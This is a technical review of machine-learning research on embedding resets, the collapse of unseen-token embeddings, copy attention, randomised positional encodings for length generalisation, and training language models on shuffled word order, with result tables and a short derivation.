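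The embeddings suggest why the model lost structural in-context learning. During ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors that training had started with. The model began to fail on random vectors around the time a probe could first read a word's part of speech from its embedding. By then, a random vector was unlike anything the later layers normally received. Raising weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on this loss, although regularisation had preserved a different kind of in-context learning for Singh and colleagues.

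### Active forgetting

Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, introduced periodic resets to help English models learn other languages. They started from an existing method:

1. Train a model on English text.
2. Freeze its layers and learn a new embedding table from text in the new language.
3. Separately, freeze the English embeddings and train the layers on a task with English examples.
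4. Combine the new embeddings with the layers trained on the task.

This works well with plenty of text in the new language, but poorly with fewer than about 10 million tokens. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the layers had never been trained with an embedding table that restarted from random values. They therefore reset the embeddings every 1,000 updates during English training. Over 125,000 updates, the layers were trained with about 125 successive tables. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients for the embeddings and restarted their learning-rate schedule. The loss jumped after each reset and then recovered.

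The table shows accuracy on XNLI, the sentence-comparison task from the Fake-English experiments, after the models had learned each new language from only 5 million tokens. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Language | Standard training | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 languages | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Thai | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| Arabic | 41.2 | 59.5 |
| Spanish | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| Vietnamese | 65.8 | 62.8 |
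| English, without adaptation | 86.1 | 85.1 |

The gains were largest for languages unlike English, and the English score fell by one point. The models trained with resets also adapted faster, averaging 57.8% after 5,000 steps, when the standard models were still near chance at 37.2%. Chen and colleagues think that standard layers rely on shortcuts tied to one set of embeddings, but they did not examine what the layers had learned.

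Anand and colleagues applied the same method to their artificial task. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the model became almost perfect on random vectors, whatever the word frequencies. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the model took almost 60,000 steps to rely more on context than on memory for the most common words, because words that occur so often create more pressure to memorise them. The resets also made the model stop relying on memorised parts of speech altogether, which would be a serious disadvantage when the context doesn't provide the answer.

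### Temporary and probabilistic forgetting

As a compromise, temporary forgetting resets the embeddings every k steps for the first N steps and then lets them train normally. In Anand and colleagues' experiments, the resets first forced the layers to learn a strategy that works with any embeddings. After the resets stopped, the model memorised the common words but kept the general strategy for rare words and random vectors. The embeddings of common words formed clusters again, while those of rare words stayed close to random starting values.

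A larger N made the model rely more on context for common words. A small N only sometimes preserved the ability, and the researchers had to search for good values of k and N for each word distribution. In the repeated version of the image-labelling task, they reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for 8,000 steps. The model handled random vectors and kept about 90% of its use of memorised labels for common tokens.

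The resets teach the layers to do without stored meanings only when new vectors resemble those used in training. The random test vectors came from the same distribution as the starting embeddings, and models trained with either kind of forgetting did not generalise to random vectors in general. For example, they failed on coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and had only partial success with a bell curve that had a much larger mean and spread. Anand and colleagues argue that no network could work with every kind of vector.

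Anand and colleagues devised probabilistic forgetting for models that are already trained. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps and gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step. After each step, they restored the original embedding table, so only the layers changed permanently.

On the syllogisms, accuracy with a random X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with a random X well below chance. The text contained no special training in syllogisms, so the improvement must have come from practice with random vectors. But the evidence is limited to one form of syllogism with two possible answers. Only X was random, and the model never had to output a token with an unfamiliar vector.

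### How unseen tokens come to share a vector

Anand and colleagues drew new random vectors for their tests. In contrast, training keeps changing the vector of a token that is in the vocabulary but unused during training. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (*To See the Unseen*) found that such tokens end up with almost the same unembedding.

This can happen because the model assigns some probability to every token at every step. Let u_i be the unembedding of an unseen token i, h the model's final vector at some position, and p_i the probability it gives to token i there. Since i is never the correct answer, training always pushes its probability down. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of gradient descent gives

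u_i ← (1 − λη)u_i − η · average(p_i h)

where the average is over the training positions. For a second unseen token j, subtracting the two updates gives

u_j − u_i ← (1 − λη)(u_j − u_i) − η · average((p_j − p_i)h)

The probabilities of i and j differ only because their scores, h · u_i and h · u_j, differ. The mean value theorem from calculus turns this into

p_j − p_i = q · h · (u_j − u_i)

for some q between p_i and p_j. If the length of h is at most r, and p is the highest probability that either token receives at any position, then

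new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

The two vectors therefore move closer together whenever r²p is less than λ. Layer normalisation, which rescales the coordinates of h to a standard size, keeps r from growing. As the model learns never to predict the unseen tokens, p approaches zero, so r²p falls below λ.

The bound proved by Lazić and colleagues is looser than necessary. Of two unseen tokens, the one with the higher score also has the higher probability, so training pushes it down harder. This shrinks the difference between their scores, but Lazić and colleagues treat the effect as if it could increase the distance between the tokens. When the step is small enough that η(λ + r²p) is at most 1, the factor 1 − λη is enough, and two unseen tokens never move apart.

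### Why weight decay alone is too slow

The main experiments used a peak learning rate of η = 0.0001 and a weight decay of λ = 0.001. With these values, weight decay alone would shrink the distance by one ten-millionth (ηλ) at each step, or about 0.5% over the full 50,000 steps. Halving the distance would take nearly 7 million steps.

Weight decay also cannot explain why the vectors end up pointing in the same direction. Shrinking two perpendicular vectors brings their ends closer together but leaves them perpendicular. Lazić and colleagues measured the collapse by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and found that unseen tokens became much more similar to one another than seen tokens did, even without weight decay (λ = 0). The collapse was worse with stronger decay and most pronounced with layer normalisation before the output.

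The missing cause is probably a shift that all unseen tokens share, because each update pushes them away from roughly the same average of h. Under plain gradient descent, this push shrinks as p shrinks. But the models were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each coordinate's update by a running average of its recent size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of about η if its direction stays the same.

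A shared shift of this kind could produce the collapse quickly. Suppose that the unseen tokens start with perpendicular vectors of length s and all receive the same shift, of length c, in another perpendicular direction. Their cosine similarity is then

c² / (c² + s²)

It reaches 0.9 when c is three times s. If the starting vectors have length 1 and 1,024 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.03. At the full learning rate, Adam could move every coordinate three times that far in about 1,000 steps. Real gradients vary in direction, so the collapse would take longer, but a run of 50,000 steps leaves plenty of time for it.

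*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) supports this explanation with an analysis of a simplified model in which each token has a single adjustable score. It proves that sign descent, a close relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, lowers the score of a token that never occurs by the learning rate η at every step, however unlikely the token already is. In a small language model with 2,048 unused tokens, their average log-probability was −27.4 under Adam and −13.5 under gradient descent with momentum, corresponding to probabilities of about one in 800 billion and one in 700,000.

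Kar used an untied output layer and did not measure the angles between the unused tokens' vectors, so the link to the collapse remains an inference. Training the logic models with Coupled Adam, which shares the running average across the vocabulary, could test it. In Kar's experiment, Coupled Adam kept the unused tokens' log-probability at −13.2. If the shared shift causes the collapse, the collapse should be much weaker with this optimiser.

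Rare tokens can have a similar problem. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that in a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, the embeddings of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary clustered together first, followed by those of more common tokens.

### Copy attention

A model has trouble writing even a single unseen token, because training has taught it never to do so. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proposed making copying easier by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to each attention head. Lazić and colleagues instead added separate heads that only copy.

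A normal attention head takes a weighted average of vectors that earlier layers have processed, then transforms the result. A copy head takes a weighted average of the original input embeddings and adds it to the model's final vector, just before the output. If a copy head attends only to the token U, it adds U's embedding. Since the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, this raises U's score.

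The method works less well when several unseen tokens have similar vectors. If U1 and U2 have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, copying U1 adds 1 to U1's score and 0.9 to U2's, so the model has to tell them apart by a difference of 0.1. If the vectors were perpendicular, copying U1 would leave U2's score unchanged.

### Logic problems with unseen symbols

Lazić and colleagues tested these ideas on logic problems. A simple example has the rule "If A then B", the fact "A" and the query "B?". The model had to write out its reasoning, adding one new fact at a time, and then answer yes or no. The actual problems had up to 20 symbols and 40 rules. Half of the answers were yes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

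The models had 10 layers and 60 to 75 million parameters, and they trained on a constant supply of new problems. The researchers varied the number of symbols used in training from 150 to 9,600 and kept 100 further tokens out of the training data. One test replaced the query symbol with an unseen token, and another replaced all the symbols with unseen tokens. The table summarises the results. All the models did well with familiar symbols.

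| Embeddings | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Failed with one or more unseen symbols | Succeeded with one unseen symbol if training used enough symbols, but failed when all were unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Succeeded with unseen symbols | Succeeded with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Succeeded if training used enough symbols | Succeeded with unseen symbols |
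| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps | Failed once the resets stopped | Succeeded unless training used only 150 symbols |

The standard model's written reasoning shows how it fails with one unseen symbol. In one problem, "enchanting" implied the unseen token, which was also the query. The model instead wrote that "enchanting" implied "ugliest", a familiar word, and later answered "no". Most errors were a "no" where the correct answer was "yes". Collapse cannot be the cause, because there was no second unseen symbol to confuse with the first.

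Copy attention solved this problem, but not always permanently. Models trained with 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols could all copy a single unseen symbol early in training, but only the model with 9,600 still could at the end. When all the symbols were unseen, copy attention failed at every number of training symbols, as we would expect if the model could hardly tell unseen symbols apart.

Freezing or resetting the embeddings keeps the unseen vectors distinct, but resetting only the logic symbols worked less well than resetting every token, including words such as "if" and "then". Freezing only the symbols also worked less well. These results surprised Lazić and colleagues, who have no explanation for them. The cause may be that the trained embeddings of the other tokens become much longer than the random ones. Işık and colleagues used partly random embeddings, which worked well only when the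 learned and random parts were scaled to equal length. Scaling the logic models' embeddings in the same way would test this explanation.

On C4, a large collection of web text, models with 4 to 16 layers had considerably higher loss when every embedding was frozen than when the embeddings were trained. Copy attention slightly reduced the loss, particularly in small models.

Another way to avoid unseen tokens is to spell each new symbol with several familiar tokens, such as letters. In a preliminary experiment, models handled new combinations of letters well if the combinations were no longer than those in training. One extra letter reduced accuracy. Some models cut the longer symbols short, and others confused symbols that began with the same letters.

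### Why temporary resets worked in only one study

Anand and colleagues found that the benefit of temporary resets lasted after the resets stopped. In the logic experiments by Lazić and colleagues, it lasted only with copy attention. The most important difference between the studies is probably in the test tokens. Anand and colleagues used new, untrained random vectors. Lazić and colleagues used tokens that had stayed in the vocabulary, so training could change their vectors for another 40,000 steps after the last reset. By the end, these vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

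The standard logic model may therefore have kept a general strategy but lost the ability to tell the test tokens apart, or it may have lost the strategy itself. Giving the 100 unseen tokens new random vectors just before the test would distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the layers had kept the strategy.

Other differences may also have contributed. The logic models had to write unseen symbols repeatedly in a long chain of reasoning, where one wrong symbol can make the answer wrong, while the part-of-speech task required only three words. Anand and colleagues searched for the best reset schedule for each word distribution. Lazić and colleagues tried resets every 100 or 1,000 steps, either for 10,000 steps or for the whole run, but tried no duration in between.

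For the same reason, collapse explains less of Anand and colleagues' results than Lazić and colleagues suggest. Newly drawn random vectors have not collapsed, so the standard models in the part-of-speech task must have failed on them for another reason. The separate clusters of nouns and adjectives are a better explanation. Resets seem to help by giving the layers practice with random vectors and by keeping unused tokens distinguishable for as long as the resets continue.

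### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Collapse also occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 models have tied embeddings and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, including 99 that the developers left unused for others to define. Lazić and colleagues compared these tokens' embeddings with those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens. The table shows the average cosine similarity within each group for the instruction-tuned versions.

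| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens | Used tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike in every model, but the effect is much weaker in the larger ones. Lazić and colleagues link this to the larger models' wider embeddings. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

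The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, using 80 symbols that were either unused tokens, English adjectives or letters. The model reached about 90% accuracy in fewer than 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. It saw the same symbols in fine-tuning and in the test, so this experiment measures how quickly it can learn to use them, not whether it can generalise to unseen ones.

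The tenfold difference may not be due to collapse alone. The model has used the embeddings for adjectives and letters many times, and letters often serve as variable names in ordinary text. A fairer comparison would give the unused tokens new random vectors of normal length before fine-tuning. If the model then learned about as quickly as it did with letters, collapse would be the main problem, and anyone using the spare tokens could easily avoid it.

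## Randomising position labels while keeping the order

A position that never occurs in training can cause the same kind of problem as an unseen token. If the longest training sequence has 40 tokens, the model never trains on position 41, and it may fail on longer inputs even in simple tasks such as reversing a string. Length generalisation means staying accurate on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers have tried to improve it by giving short training sequences random position labels from a much longer range.

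### Why long inputs are unfamiliar

The problem depends on how the model encodes positions. A learned encoding has one trainable vector for each position, so the vectors beyond the longest training sequence keep their random starting values. A sinusoidal encoding computes its vectors from sines and cosines of the position number. In a model of width 64, one coordinate is cos(position/100). It falls only from 1 to 0.92 over the first 40 positions but reaches −1 at position 314, so later layers receive a value in that coordinate that they were not trained on.

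Encodings based on distance have a similar problem. Two tokens in a sequence of 40 are at most 39 positions apart, but in a sequence of 500 they can be 499 apart. ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score of a pair of tokens in proportion to their distance, so long inputs produce larger penalties than any in training.

### Drawing a sorted subset of positions

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, proposed a method that works with any of these encodings. It needs a range L larger than the longest test input. For each training batch, the program:

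1. draws a sequence length n, up to the maximum training length;
2. draws n different whole numbers at random from 1 to L;
3. sorts them in ascending order;
4. gives the smallest number to the first token, the next to the second, and so on, and computes the position encodings from these numbers.

The program also draws positions in this way at test time.

Take the four-word sequence "dogs chase black cats" and a range of 10. If the draw is 2, 3, 7 and 9, the model receives:

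dogs (2) chase (3) black (7) cats (9)

The labels always keep the words in order, but they no longer give a word's absolute position, because the first word could have any label from 1 to 7. They don't give exact distances either. Here the labels of "dogs" and "chase" differ by one and those of "chase" and "black" differ by four, although both pairs are neighbours. The labels still carry approximate information about position, since the first word's label averages 2.2 over all draws and the last word's averages 8.8.

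The networks in these experiments had no causal mask, so all their information about position came from the labels. A causal mask would also have provided some.

### From 40 symbols to 500

Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks, with about 250,000 parameters, on 15 tasks with sequences of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, with L set to 2,048. The table shows percentage accuracy with ordinary positions first and randomised positions second. In the missing-digit task, a binary string appears twice in a row with one digit hidden, which the network has to supply. Guessing would give 50% on each of the three tasks shown and about 40% on average over all 15.

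| Encoding | Average of 15 tasks | Reversing a string | Missing digit | Binary addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| Sinusoidal | 42.1 → 60.3 | 50.6 → 75.6 | 51.3 → 52.5 | 49.8 → 64.4 |
| Relative (learned from distances) | 51.2 → 65.8 | 58.3 → 95.1 | 54.0 → 100.0 | 54.3 → 64.5 |
| ALiBi | 47.2 → 57.0 | 62.3 → 77.1 | 54.3 → 79.7 | 51.4 → 56.2 |
| Rotary | 42.6 → 62.2 | 51.9 → 69.9 | 56.5 → 88.7 | 50.4 → 60.2 |
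| Learned | 41.2 → 54.7 | 50.7 → 52.9 | 51.0 → 52.7 | 49.8 → 61.7 |

Randomisation raised the average for every encoding. The best randomised encoding on each task beat the best ordinary one by a mean of 12 percentage points. These figures come from the best of 30 runs, with ten random starts at each of three learning rates, so they show what a design can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. On string reversal, the randomised relative encoding reached 95.1% in its best run but averaged 77.1% over the ten starts at its best learning rate.

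Several tasks hardly improved. The best accuracy rose from 51.9% to 52.6% on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) and from 52.4% to 53.3% on square roots, but fell from 52.2% to 52.1% on binary multiplication. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the digits, so unfamiliar positions are unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers could not even fit their training data on parity. With strings of only eight digits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%.

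Randomised positions also save computation, because the amount attention needs grows with the square of the sequence length. On the missing-digit task, Ruoss and colleagues compared their method with training an ordinary relative encoding on sequences of up to 500 symbols. The randomised model reached 90% test accuracy about 35 times faster. It completed only 7.6 times as many training steps per second (168.4 against 22.1), so it must also have needed fewer steps.

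The method cannot handle sequences with more tokens than L, the number of available position labels. If L is 2,048, for example, 3,000 tokens cannot all have different labels. Varying L between 1,024 and 8,192 made little difference on the two tasks tested, but Ruoss and colleagues expect poor results if L is far larger than the sequence lengths.

### Continuous positions

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed this limit by drawing fractions in place of whole numbers. During training, Random Float Sampling draws one number between 0 and 1 for each token, sorts the numbers and multiplies them by a constant, usually 1,000. At test time, the positions are no longer random. Token i gets the position

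1,000 × (2i − 1) / (2 × max(training length, test length))

With a training length of 4, a test sequence of four tokens gets the positions 125, 375, 625 and 875. A sequence of eight gets 62.5, 187.5 and so on up to 937.5. Inputs longer than the training length have more tokens in the same range, while shorter ones keep the usual spacing.

Random Float Sampling works with sinusoidal, rotary and ALiBi encodings. In one test, models learned to copy sequences of up to 20 items and then had to copy up to 40. With sinusoidal encodings, the method kept roughly 80% accuracy at twice the training length, while a model without position encodings fell to around 20% at 1.5 times the training length. ALiBi also improved on every task, but by less, and it still did worse than the model without position encodings on four of them, including reversal and addition.

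In these experiments, models given random whole numbers as position labels often did poorly even at the training lengths, where Ruoss and colleagues had reported little or no drop in performance. Shimizu and colleagues attribute the poor results to insufficient training. Their models trained for 40,000 steps, compared with 2 million in the earlier study.

The evidence from ordinary language is much weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters on web text and tested them on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They set the training length to each benchmark's median question length, so about half the questions were longer. On these longer questions, randomising position labels raised average accuracy from 34.47% to 35.78%, close to the ordinary model's 35.84% on the shorter questions.

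Nearly 90% of this gain comes from two of the seven benchmarks. One is WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two words. The score there rose from 46.20% to 50.17%, which is no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, the ordinary model's score fell from 35.82% on short questions to 25.24% on long ones, which is about the level of guessing. Random Float Sampling scored slightly lower on the long questions, at 24.56%. The average therefore does not show that the method restored an ability the ordinary model had lost on longer text.

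### Familiar positions or less dependence on them

These gains have two possible explanations. Randomisation may work simply because the model has already trained with the positions it sees at test time. Or it may stop the model from learning to rely on absolute positions and exact distances in short sequences, which would mislead it on long ones.

Some evidence favours the familiarity explanation. Ruoss and colleagues compared the internal activations of two networks that reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly. On strings of 150, the network with ordinary relative positions fell to 59.6% accuracy, and the activations in its third and fourth layers moved away from their usual values. The network with randomised positions was 99.4% accurate on the longer strings, and its activations for the two lengths overlapped.

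Shimizu and colleagues also found that a model can depend heavily on how its random labels are distributed. They trained one model with labels drawn from a bell curve, so labels near either end of the range were rare. The model copied none of the longer sequences correctly when the test labels were evenly spaced, but its accuracy was 81.9% when they were spaced to match the bell curve, close to the standard method's 83.7%. A model that used only the order of the labels would have done equally well with either spacing.

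But training on every position is not enough. In Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, each of the 2,048 vectors in the randomised learned encoding was trained about 20,000 times, yet the encoding reached only 52.9% on string reversal. The network still had to learn from examples how the vectors relate to one another, whereas sinusoidal and relative encodings partly build in those relations. *Indexing* (2026) reports a related failure in models that have to look up a bit by its position. After training only on 64-bit inputs, they were close to chance on inputs half as long, which should contain no new positions. These models had never trained on varying lengths, so their solution could depend on the input being 64 bits long.

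When Ruoss and colleagues left the random position labels unsorted, their networks with sinusoidal position encodings stayed near chance on every task except one that doesn't depend on order. In a network without a causal mask, leaving the labels unsorted has the same effect as shuffling the tokens.

The exception, cycle navigation, provides some evidence that position can be a harmful cue. The network receives a series of steps around a circle and has to report where they end, which doesn't depend on their order. The best network without position encodings reached 61.9%, while those with ordinary encodings reached 23.0% to 37.6%. Randomised rotary positions raised the best score to 73.6%. The networks with ordinary encodings had evidently not learned to ignore position, though the unfamiliar values may have made it harmful. Results varied widely between runs.

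Pretrained models provide more direct evidence. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that natively supports inputs of 32,000 tokens. The training questions required combining three facts scattered through up to about 8,000 tokens of text. YaRN rescales rotary encodings to cover longer inputs. PoSE cuts each training text into two pieces and inserts a random gap in the position numbers between them, much like the random block offsets in Musat and colleagues' symmetry analysis. The table shows percentage accuracy.

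| Fine-tuning method | Up to 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 95.1 | 92.5 | 63.0 |
| Randomised positions | 82.9 | 84.9 | 72.8 |
| PoSE | 92.4 | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| YaRN | 90.5 | 89.5 | 67.2 |
| YaRN with randomised positions | 91.4 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest comparison because both models used YaRN in training and testing. Randomisation added 16.7 points at 128,000 tokens, although the random positions never went above about 16,000, so familiarity with the test positions cannot fully explain the gain. Training with irregular gaps may have made the model less dependent on exact distances, as the harmful-cue explanation predicts. The randomised method also gradually widened its range during training, and the average gain at longer lengths on a second benchmark was smaller without this schedule.

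The advantage was less clear on real documents. On LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about long texts, adding randomised positions to YaRN raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 points for Olmo3-7B. The models were tested on 131 and 138 questions respectively, so these gains amount to about two and six more correct answers.

Training with randomised positions but without YaRN lowered performance by 12.2 points at the trained lengths. Some of this loss may occur because the model was pretrained on consecutive positions, and brief fine-tuning on irregular ones disrupted what it had learned. PoSE, which keeps positions consecutive within each piece, lowered performance by only 2.7 points.

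### Tasks that need an exact position or distance

To add two long numbers, a model must match digits with the same place value, and being off by one position gives the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs reached over 98% accuracy on 100-digit numbers. Randomised positions considerably improved results with FIRE, an encoding that measures distance relative to the current token's position, but considerably worsened them with KerpleLog, which uses only the distance between two tokens. This may be because random labels stretch all distances, and FIRE partly corrects for this by comparing each distance with the current position.

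The best model also relied on letters that marked matching digits, so that 42 + 39 became "a4b2 + a3b9". It could then match a with a and b with b without measuring the distance between them. Without these letters, every encoding failed on numbers longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on 10-digit numbers and tested on 11-digit ones often used a digit next to the correct one in the addition. The best model's success therefore does not show that randomised positions are enough for exact alignment. Its success was also unreliable, since runs that were all perfect at the trained lengths differed greatly on longer numbers.

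Some exact distances transfer to longer inputs without any randomisation. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) tested one-layer models on inputs three times as long as those in training. With ordinary rotary encodings, the models scored 0.87 out of 1 at finding the previous token and 1.00 at finding the token three places back. They scored only 0.10 on copying and 0.14 on reversal, where the required distance grows with the input. Absolute position can transfer too, as models scored 0.83 with sinusoidal encodings and 1.00 with learned encodings at finding the first token.

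Randomised labels would make it harder for a model to find the token three places back. With 40 labels drawn from 2,048, that token's label differs from the current token's by about 150 on average, and the exact difference changes with every draw. The model would have to count the tokens in between or use a causal mask. Nobody appears to have measured this difficulty separately from the other effects of randomisation.

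The October 2026 study by Altabaa and colleagues tested nine position encodings, but none was randomised, so it does not settle the question. The nine are two versions without explicit positions, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, YaRN, ALiBi and three learned relative encodings. To succeed, a model trained on problems of size 8 to 32 had to keep its accuracy, adjusted for guessing, above 90% at every tested size up to 256. No encoding succeeded on all tasks. Sinusoidal encodings generalised when the model had to report the symbol at a given position among the first 20. Relative encodings worked when it had to find the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and report what followed. Only a model without position encodings succeeded at tracking brackets nested to any depth.

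Sinusoidal encodings succeeded on the lookup task, where the answer depends on absolute position and every position to be looked up had appeared in training. This is evidence against treating absolute position as harmful in general. Altabaa and colleagues could add randomised versions of the same encodings to their comparison to show whether the methods that improve copying and reversal also make lookup worse.

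## Training on shuffled word order

Shuffling a sentence changes the order of its tokens, which random position labels do not. Each word keeps its usual identity, so shuffling is the opposite of renaming symbols. A model trained on shuffled sentences can still learn which words tend to occur together, but it should not be able to learn who did what to whom. Such models nevertheless do well on many standard tests, partly because the tests rarely depend on word order and partly because shuffling preserves some of the order.

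### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models with 125 million parameters from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa learns by filling in masked tokens. They shuffled the words of each sentence so that none stayed in its original place. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups. For another model, they drew words at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, which also removes information about which words share a sentence.

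They then fine-tuned every model on normal text for a range of tasks. The first results column below averages six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and PAWS. In PAWS, the model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The parsing probe uses the model's internal vectors to predict which word each word grammatically depends on. The agreement test puts a distracting noun between subject and verb, and the pretrained model itself chooses between a singular and a plural verb, so guessing gives 50%. All figures are percentages.

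| Pretraining text | Average of seven tasks | PAWS | Parsing probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled in groups of four | 87.3 | 94.3 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled in groups of two | 86.6 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 61.3 |
| Single words shuffled within sentences | 85.3 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Single words shuffled within blocks of 512 tokens | 78.8 | 77.3 | – | – |
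| Normal, but no position embeddings | 71.0 | 57.2 | – | – |
| Random words | 70.1 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 65.4 |
| No pretraining | 67.3 | 56.6 | – | – |

Pretraining on normal text adds 21.4 points to the average, and pretraining on fully shuffled sentences adds 18.0, about 84% as much. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning which words occur together, not grammar.

The models may also have learned about word order during fine-tuning. To check this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too and tested on normal sentences. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the normally pretrained model fell only from 92.5% to 89.3%. On PAWS, the same model fell from 94.5% to 72.0%, and the model pretrained on shuffled sentences fell from 89.7% to 73.3%. PAWS therefore requires word order, but models can learn most of what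 they need about it during fine-tuning. Normal pretraining had a clearer advantage when there were few fine-tuning examples.

The two grammar tests give different results. On the parsing probe, shuffling words in groups lowered scores only slightly. But the model trained on random words scored 80.1%, although its training text contained no grammar, so the probe must have learned much of the parsing from its own labelled examples. With a more powerful parser on top, the model trained on shuffled words scored slightly higher than the normal one (95.9% against 95.4%). The agreement test involves no extra training, and every form of shuffling lowered its scores sharply. Tests without extra training are better evidence of what pretraining has taught a model about grammar.

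### How order survives the shuffle

In the table, the model without position embeddings averages 71.0% and the model trained on shuffled sentences averages 85.3%. The gap is puzzling because the first model cannot use word order and the second had no word order to learn from. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, looked for the cause in the same models. They gave the models normal sentences and trained a simple probe to tell which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without position embeddings. The shuffled model had evidently learned to use its position embeddings.

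Much of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokeniser cut them into pieces. For example, in the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", GPT-2's tokeniser cuts the last word into "books", "he" and "lf".

| Step | Shuffle first, then cut | Cut first, then shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | very bookshelf He messy his cleans | He / cleans / his / very / messy / books / he / lf |
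| 2 | very / books / he / lf / He / messy / his / cleans | lf / messy / He / books / cleans / he / very / his |

In the left column, "books", "he" and "lf" are still adjacent and in order. If training masks "lf", the best clue is in the two positions before it. Across millions of sentences, the model learns to attend to neighbouring positions, which remains useful when it is fine-tuned on normal text. In the right column, the pieces are scattered, so position gives no such clue.

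Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed the difference with small models trained on 100,000 sentences. Shuffling before cutting produced position embeddings with clear regular patterns, much like those of the full-sized models, while shuffling after cutting produced weaker patterns.

Some word order survives shuffling. A random shuffle of n different words leaves any given pair of neighbours side by side, in the original order, with probability 1/n, so on average a five-word sentence keeps a fifth of its neighbouring pairs and a 25-word sentence keeps a twenty-fifth. Sentence length is another clue, because some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences. When Ravishankar and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, the patterns in the position embeddings disappeared. They returned when the random words for short and long sentences came from different distributions.

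Information about word order could also have leaked through the random seed. Sinha and colleagues had used the same seed for every sentence, so sentences of the same length were generally rearranged in the same way, and a model could in principle learn to undo this. They repeated the experiment with varying seeds and got nearly the same results, with a seven-task average of 85.7%. However, the paper describes this control inconsistently, in one place as a new seed for every sentence and in another as a new seed for each fifth of the corpus. If there were only five seeds, the rearrangements would still be quite regular.

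### Which tasks need word order

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harder tasks. In COPA, the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in ReCoRD, it supplies a name missing from a statement about a news article. In the Winograd and WinoGrande tasks, it works out who or what a word refers to. The figures are percentages.

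| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled words | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Winograd | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Shuffling lowered scores only slightly on COPA but by 7 to 12 points on the last three tasks. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, it removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing, even though fine-tuning used normal sentences. In one Winograd example, Sid explains his theory to Mark, but "he" can't convince "him". Swapping the two names changes the answer without changing which words appear. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from word associations alone, which probably explains why shuffling lowers scores more here than on GLUE.

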